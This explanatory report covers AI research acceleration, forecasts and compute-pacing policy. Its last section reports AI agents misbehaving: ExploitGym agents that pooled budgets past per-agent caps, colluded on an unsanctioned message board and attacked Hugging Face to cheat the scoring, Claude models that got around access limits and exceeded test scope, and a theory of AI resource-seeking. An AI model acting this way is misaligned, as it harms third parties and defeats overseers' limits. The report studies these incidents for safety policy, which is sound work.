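Davidson also objects that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. An algorithm that is twice as efficient allows twice as many experiments on the same computers. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed down, even though developers have been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments for ten years because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks large experiments are strictly necessary, but it is weaker if progress was sustained by total research compute, which was growing throughout. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found only at larger scale are also a reason to doubt that small experiments can replace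 large ones.

Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below about 30 implausible. That is a judgement about what very many excellent researchers could do, which nobody has observed. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year on fixed hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%.

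### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on this question comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. It tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

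The main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lewis's objection to the ECI also applies, since "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on a scale that nobody can show is the true one.

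METR's two November reports seem to date the acceleration differently. Time horizons were already doubling every three to four months in models released since 2024, so they show no clear second speed-up in 2026, while Anthropic's index shows one from October 2025. This may be partly because the assessment includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

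Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take that finding largely on trust because the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions.

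Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. It applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when automation plausibly explains the difference. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

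METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers research compute instead. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs double, progress doubles and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra research compute is counted.

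The two shares are hard to separate. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused both increases, and a figure of 80% is defensible. But Tadepalli's division is more useful for forecasting what would happen if the compute were unavailable.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa guessed that overall research speed would double once AI made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive, which fits the same formula, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2.0. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa thought this made an increase of more than 2-fold plausible, but some of the code may be longer than necessary or worth very little.

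In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He argues that labour has already doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strongest views of compute as a bottleneck. He still thinks compute could plausibly become the limit later.

In the CES formula with equal weights and fixed compute, a ρ of −1 puts the ceiling on acceleration at 2-fold, so labour alone could not produce a doubling. A doubling takes 4 times the labour at a ρ of 0, 4.5 times at −0.2 and 5.2 times at −0.4. Nobody can measure research labour precisely enough to tell these values apart, yet a ρ of 0 implies no ceiling, while −0.2 implies a ceiling of 32-fold and −0.4 one of 5.7-fold. If Tadepalli is right that much of the gain came from compute, or if the true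 acceleration is only 1.4-fold, a ρ of −1 also remains possible.

The kind of labour AI supplies also matters. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI supplies plenty of programming labour but little good judgement about which experiments to run, judgement becomes the scarce input, and neither more compute nor more copies of the same model would fix the shortage.

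### How other forecasts compare

The simplest alternative to a model is to extend the trend. The result depends heavily on where the trend starts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's January tasks. METR's three doubling times give these horizons a year later:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
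| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

METR reported 27 hours, which lies between the first two, though the tasks had changed again by then. The starting point was also uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 12 hours.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after agents did better than expected on large software projects, she raised this to more than 100 hours for the kind of tasks METR used, and doubted that METR could measure it. The November figures were close to her January forecast and below her March one, but they are only weak evidence against the March forecast because METR's new tasks are harder, and 100 hours on the old tasks might correspond to much less on the new ones.

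Whitfill's model would have done no worse than the seven-month trend, because OpenAI's projected compute growth doesn't slow until about 2028. For the same reason, the 2026 results can't test the model's most distinctive prediction, that horizon growth will slow when compute growth does. But the results do count against its claim that compute growth alone determines how fast horizons grow.

The AI Futures Model, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in December 2025, includes the feedback that Whitfill leaves out. It uses the trend in horizons to estimate when AI will automate programming, then combines programming labour and research compute with a CES formula. It treats skill at choosing experiments as a separate input. The extra detail requires many parameters that nobody has measured. In February 2026, Kwa published a simpler version with eight parameters in METR's *Notes*.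 It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

Trend extrapolation now gives much earlier dates. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal figures on automation and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations assume that nothing will become scarce, and only Anthropic and METR have seen most of the evidence on whether that is true.

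### Which inputs change the answer

The next table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and extends the trend under different assumptions. It counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000. In the last row, compute growth falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year at the start of 2028, and horizon growth falls in proportion.

| Assumption | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
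| Doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| The same, but true horizons are 2.3 times shorter | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| The same, at 80% reliability | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| 3.6 months, then slower compute growth from 2028 | September 2027 | July 2030 |

The 80% row uses METR's ratio of about 5 between the two horizons. All the dates for one-month tasks fall before 2029, the year Whitfill's model projected for them even without a slowdown. A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay these tasks, but would delay one-year tasks by almost two years. Compute therefore matters most for distant milestones. For nearer milestones, the reliability a user needs changes the date about as much as the choice between the fast and slow trends.

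The table leaves out any further acceleration from AI research. Such acceleration would move all the dates earlier, by an amount that depends on ρ and on how much of the research work AI can do. The table also applies only to tasks like METR's, with clear instructions and checkable answers.

Money is one limit on future compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing 10-fold a year, became a larger share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold. Neither company's own growth sped up. If Anthropic's spending on compute, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, grew 4-fold a year for three more years,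 it would reach about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly 8% of the current American economy. Growth at this rate has to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy much larger.

Chips and power are less restrictive over the same period. Epoch AI projected training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit, followed by chip production. A developer starting from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 would reach that size by increasing compute 3-fold a year instead of 4-fold. By Whitfill's formula, this slower growth would lengthen a 3.6-month doubling time only to about 4.5 months. The slowdown could be sharper if bigger data centres take longer to build, as Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025. A developer that needs several years to plan and build a site has to commit the money before it knows what the previous generation of models will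 earn.

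## Capping the compute of AI developers

Compute is the easiest input to AI development for a government to limit. Regulators can count it, because a training run takes a certain number of chips for a certain time. If an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies about 3,200 of them for three months. Chip production is also concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. A government can also stop someone from getting a chip, which is harder to do with an algorithm because anyone who reads about it can use it.

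Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it, so a compute cap can apply before the model is built, whereas a rule based only on test results would apply afterwards. The timing matters because more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

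A compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that performance rose fairly predictably with compute and that worrying abilities were likely to appear in the most capable models, so a threshold could cover those models and exempt the rest of the industry.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The resulting duties have applied since August 2025, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes. Providers must test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission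 could fine these providers from August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The same compute threshold triggered a reporting requirement under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

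These laws require developers to take precautions, but they don't limit how much training developers can do. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely, has proposed an international agreement that would set such limits. The table lists the agreement's three limits, as Ruiloba Portilla summarises them, with the two legal thresholds.

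| Compute | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI proposal | Training needs declaration, approval and oversight |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI proposal | Ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI proposal | Ban on training |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Transparency duties |

Epoch AI's estimates show that a compute threshold can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU's threshold and GPT-4 above it, although Kimi K2.5 is far more capable. GPT-5 would probably fall below California's threshold. MIRI's ban would have covered all three models.

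Better methods also weaken a fixed threshold over time. If they make compute 2.8 times as productive each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do after 27 months what used to take 10²⁵. MIRI's proposal would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The EU can tolerate some misclassified models, because its threshold only decides which models get extra scrutiny and the Commission can add others. Errors matter more under a ban, since a dangerous model below the threshold would be legal.

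### Ord's objection

Ord argues that inference compute could undermine these thresholds. For example, a developer could train a model just below the threshold and then let it run for longer on each task, so that it performs like a model above the threshold.

The developer could also use inference to produce better training data. In a process called iterated distillation and amplification, a model works on each problem at length, the developer trains a new model of similar size on the results, and the cycle repeats. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way, by training its network to predict the moves that a long search had chosen. The final model could be below the compute cap and still not need much inference compute per task.

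A model that needs more inference compute per task costs more to run, which limits how widely people can use it. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. This would slow the automation of whole industries, but it wouldn't stop someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as instructions for a weapon.

Ruiloba Portilla, who studied the objection on a MIRI fellowship, replies that in every release period scores stop rising beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any token budget. Inference alone therefore seems unlikely to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

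On exam-style questions, the gains from extra inference compute have to flatten eventually because the tests have a maximum score. On AISI's hacking puzzles, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. For programming and formal mathematics, Villalobos and Atkinson's rough rates imply that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 5 to 6 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute. An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost $1,000 to $10,000, which is far too much for a chatbot but might be acceptable to someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software. A regulator can allow for some of this by setting the training threshold an order of magnitude or two below the level that causes concern.

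There is much less evidence on whether developers can get around thresholds with generated training data. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size Chinchilla's rule prescribes, and that running them has become much cheaper. Both trends make generating data cheaper, but both would also occur if developers only wanted to serve customers cheaply. Released models don't show whether their developers repeat the cycle. The cycle may also have a limit. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models below a certain size could not learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data.

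A single round of distillation works and uses very little compute. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1. If each example had 10,000 tokens, generating them all and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting discarded answers. This is a fiftieth of MIRI's limit on post-training. The EU counts compute for generating synthetic data towards its threshold, but this amount would rarely make a model exceed it. MIRI's post-training limit would restrict large reinforcement learning runs much more than distillation. A ban on large training runs would stop developers from making stronger models to distil from, but it would not remove existing models.

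### Limiting the share used for research

Thresholds for individual training runs don't cover the compute that developers use for experiments. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they divide all their compute and then limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. The project calls measures of this kind "pacing". Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an example company.

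| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which chips and data it used, and whether the output fed into training. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into categories. Customer conversations that the company later trains on would count as capabilities work, as would any safety research that also makes models more capable. An outside auditor would check the results.

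On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities. They worry most about companies that misclassify capabilities work or do it on compute outside the audit, which can happen without deliberate deception. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

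*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an August proposal from the same group, is meant to avoid arguments over what counts as safety research. Companies would have to use at least a set share of their compute for customers and another for safety work whose code and outputs they publish, for example 70% and 25%. A company would have little reason to hide capabilities research in the safety share, because its competitors could read the results.

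### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. The cap would cut the example company's capabilities compute 4.4-fold, from 66% of its total compute to 15%, but the total would keep growing. If it grows 4-fold a year, 15% of the total in 13 months will equal 66% of today's total. From then on, the company has as much capabilities compute as it would have had 13 months earlier without the cap, and its algorithms are at least as good as they would have been then. The cap therefore can't delay an intelligence explosion by more than 13 months. If compute grows only 2.8-fold a year, the maximum delay is 17 months.

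The actual delay would be shorter if human or AI researchers could easily make up for missing experiments, and economists and AI forecasters still dispute whether they could. It would also be shorter if the company sold the freed compute to customers and used the revenue to buy chips faster. The estimate assumes that the cap takes effect in January, within seven weeks of the proposal's publication. It also assumes that companies comply and that auditors can tell capabilities research from other work. Larsen and Dean are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

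The date of the explosion without a cap is even less certain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to test its assumption about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a measured improvement has real value. At the group's assumed rate, the model forecasts AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. At a sixth of that rate, the forecast moves to February 2029, a larger shift than the cap would cause.

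California may adopt a version of the cap. In December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would, from April 2027, limit the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research. The bill doesn't yet give a percentage. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but object that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They think a company could do its research with new models just below that threshold, which may already be better than models trained with more compute a few months earlier. Independent checks of the compute figures would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

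### Delaying the use of new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), prefers a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a similar delay, which would start when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor.

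Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of a wait before each new AI system can help with research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because each system starts helping with research later, which also holds back the systems after it. Researchers can keep using the previous system, which is only slightly weaker, and this limits the delay.

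In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think compute caps are about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect once AI does most of the research. They would ideally combine the two, but would support either one alone if it were much easier to pass.

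A waiting period also requires detailed knowledge of how a company uses its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor has to confirm that no hidden chips are running the restricted model and that the company isn't getting research done through the version it sells to customers.

### Anthropic's pause in pretraining

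On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

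The AI Futures Project expects a compute cap to have much less effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The table compares this estimate with the group's others.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
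| Six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

The pause has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and existing models can keep working on better algorithms and data, and can use the idle chips for experiments. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, a run that starts six weeks late is about 13% more efficient than it would have been in November. Lifland calls this build-up of unused progress a software overhang. If a government held back training runs for much longer, capabilities could jump once it allowed the runs again, and a rival could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

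These estimates all come from one group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other. The group also favours much stronger measures than Anthropic does. A pause that barely delays dangerous capabilities could still serve the purpose Amodei gave for it. Six weeks may be long enough to fix a security weakness before there is a more valuable model to steal. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the research that a pause in pretraining doesn't affect.

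Other critics doubt that anyone knows how to put pacing into practice. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try it but argues that it is much easier to support in general than to defend as a particular mechanism. He warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out the details in advance. Amodei himself rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

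### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and has changed the rules several times. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. While China's compute keeps growing, this lead is only a delay. If it tripled every year, China would reach the current US level in two years. To set a lasting ceiling, export controls would have to stop that growth by preventing China from making enough chips of its own, smuggling them in or renting them abroad.

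Export controls on chips limit how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. Chinese developers can improve their models by distilling American ones, but they still need chips to run them. Parrack estimates that if the two countries had equally good AI, the US could still run about nine times as much of it as China.

Supporters of the controls can cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Critics argue that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure for this reason. Both sides could be right, since the controls could slow China now and speed up its chip industry later. Amodei wants stricter controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing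 the Frontier Essay*, names three bills that he supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Export controls also affect how far the US can slow its own developers without losing its lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. He argues that the US can give up some of this speed in return for better safety and security. But if the Chinese developer used half its compute for research, the American one would need 14% of its own to match it, so a 15% cap would remove almost all of its advantage. If the Chinese developer used 66%, as Larsen and Dean's example company does without a cap, the American one would need 19%, and a 15% cap would put it behind.

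Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. This would help only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that the US would probably need an agreement with China.

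## Capping the resources of a single AI system

A limit on a company's total compute leaves the company free to decide how much each of its systems may use. A developer or customer can also limit a single system's tokens, running time, spending and permissions. In principle, these limits restrict the damage a system can do whatever its goals are, even if its developer has badly misjudged them. For example, an agent that can spend only $20 and must stop after an hour can do only the damage possible within those limits.

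### Small budgets and small tasks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such caps as "stunting" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A developer could run an AI system on slow hardware, give it little memory or restrict the information it receives. Bostrom thought a system with too few restrictions might find a way to make itself more intelligent and escape them, while one with too many would be no more useful than ordinary software. He also doubted that withholding information would work against a very intelligent system, which could infer a great deal from small clues, such as the design of its own code.

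The engineer Eric Drexler proposed limiting the task instead of the system's intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from services that perform bounded tasks with bounded resources in a bounded time. For example, a design service could receive the specification for a bridge, a compute budget and a deadline, then return the drawings and stop. The service could be better than any human engineer without having a goal that outlasts the job. Drexler also argued that strongly optimising a system for a task tends to narrow it, because effort spent on anything else is wasted.

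However, an AI given a small task may still use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it might keep using resources to check. Suppose the first count leaves a 1% chance of error and each recount divides that chance by ten. The first recount adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. A system that maximises only the chance of success would keep recounting indefinitely. If its objective also subtracts 0.05 points for each recount, it stops after two.

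An AI system's goal can include a penalty for using resources, as in Horvitz's rule for when to stop deliberating, or someone can enforce a limit from outside. Foster argues that agents need both. An operating system normally kills a program that exceeds its memory limit, but an agent may have already spent the money or done something irreversible before it reaches a limit. He therefore wants controls that predict an agent's use of resources and intervene early. Agents can also start other agents that keep running after the first one stops, so a cap has to cover those agents as well.

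### The incentive to acquire more

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system would try to get around such limits. Computation and physical action require matter, energy, space and time, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. His example was a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special care, it would try to break into other machines and acquire resources, because both would help it win.

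Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). In their model, the world consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and its actions in a region can consume resources, produce them or both. The agent's total utility is

U = Σ Uᵢ(hᵢ),

where hᵢ is everything that happens in region i. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region j, so that Uⱼ is the same whatever happens there. Take any plan that leaves region j alone. If the agent could act there and end up with more resources than it used, without disrupting the rest of the plan, it could carry out the original plan and have a surplus. If the surplus can raise utility in another region, the original plan was not the best one. An optimal agent therefore exploits the region, even though it has no preference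 about what happens there.

In this model, a cap on the agent's starting resources works only if it is lower than the smallest amount the agent needs to get around it. Suppose an action in region j uses 8 units and returns 20. An agent that starts with 10 units can take the action and end up with 22, but an agent that starts with 7 can't take it.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent knows the consequences of its actions, finds the best plan without using any resources to think, and faces no rivals or police. The agent also needs a profitable action that it can afford. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real agent can turn $10 into $20, which is an empirical question.

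Critics doubt how far such results apply to real AI systems. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality biased these agents towards preserving their desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open later, but not towards acquiring resources in general. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in many simple environments, the best behaviour for most reward functions keeps options open. Turner later warned against applying such theorems to trained models. Training reinforces behaviour that earned reward in the past, which doesn't necessarily produce a system that plans to maximise reward.

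These objections weaken the case for expecting every capable system to seek resources. But training could still reward persistence and so teach a model to get around whatever stops it from finishing a task. That would be enough to undermine a cap, even if the model had no long-term goals.

### What agents did in 2026

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

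About 30% to 40% of the tasks in ExploitGym may be impossible to solve in the way the rules require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

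Each agent had its own budget, but the agents could pool their efforts. With a cap of 10 million tokens per agent, for example, 700 agents could spend 7 billion on a shared project. Long-running agents gave work to others, and some recruited agents that had little budget left, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agent that started the message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

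The time limits had an effect only after several days. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped the agents cheat. But a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which the investigators didn't examine, continued after 13 July.

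The agents had a narrow goal and sought access, information and help because these helped achieve it, as Omohundro predicted. The case also counts against relying on bounded tasks alone, since passing one test is about as bounded as a task can be. The case is weaker evidence about AI systems in general. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the message board, and about 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that the investigators describe as highly persistent. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

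Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from the company's own tests and daily work. Claude sometimes reached website data restricted to paying users or holders of an access token, and sometimes got around limits in its own tool for reading web pages. According to Anthropic, these cases had minimal impact, but they still show that a partial restriction can fail when a model works around it to finish a task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

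In other cases, the intended cap was not in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic's first search for such cases missed one of the four. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

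When testers deliberately give a model internet access, only instructions and the model's own restraint limit how it uses that access. AISI allowed such access in a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

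Limits that developers enforce from outside have a better record at Anthropic, though the evidence comes from the company itself. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's review of recent internal tests of unreleased models. Models had exploited several configuration errors, but the review found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own isolation software to reach outside resources. Anthropic has also added an automatic monitor that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Foster recommends this kind of early intervention.

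Training can also make a model less inclined to test its limits. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when its task is hard or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did so 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, while the later GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0% of the time. But Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, cites independent tests in which Astra still exceeded its scope. A score of zero on a test modelled on one known incident is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

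### Whether a cap can stop harm and allow useful work

Even a cap that the system can't raise is useful only if harm costs more than the work people want done. If a useful task costs at least u and the cheapest serious harm costs h, a cap B has to satisfy

u ≤ B < h.

If h is less than u, no cap on that resource will do.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, provides one estimate of h. It has strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) gives the costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

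| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). An attack on a real company with active defenders could fail or cost much more than $168.

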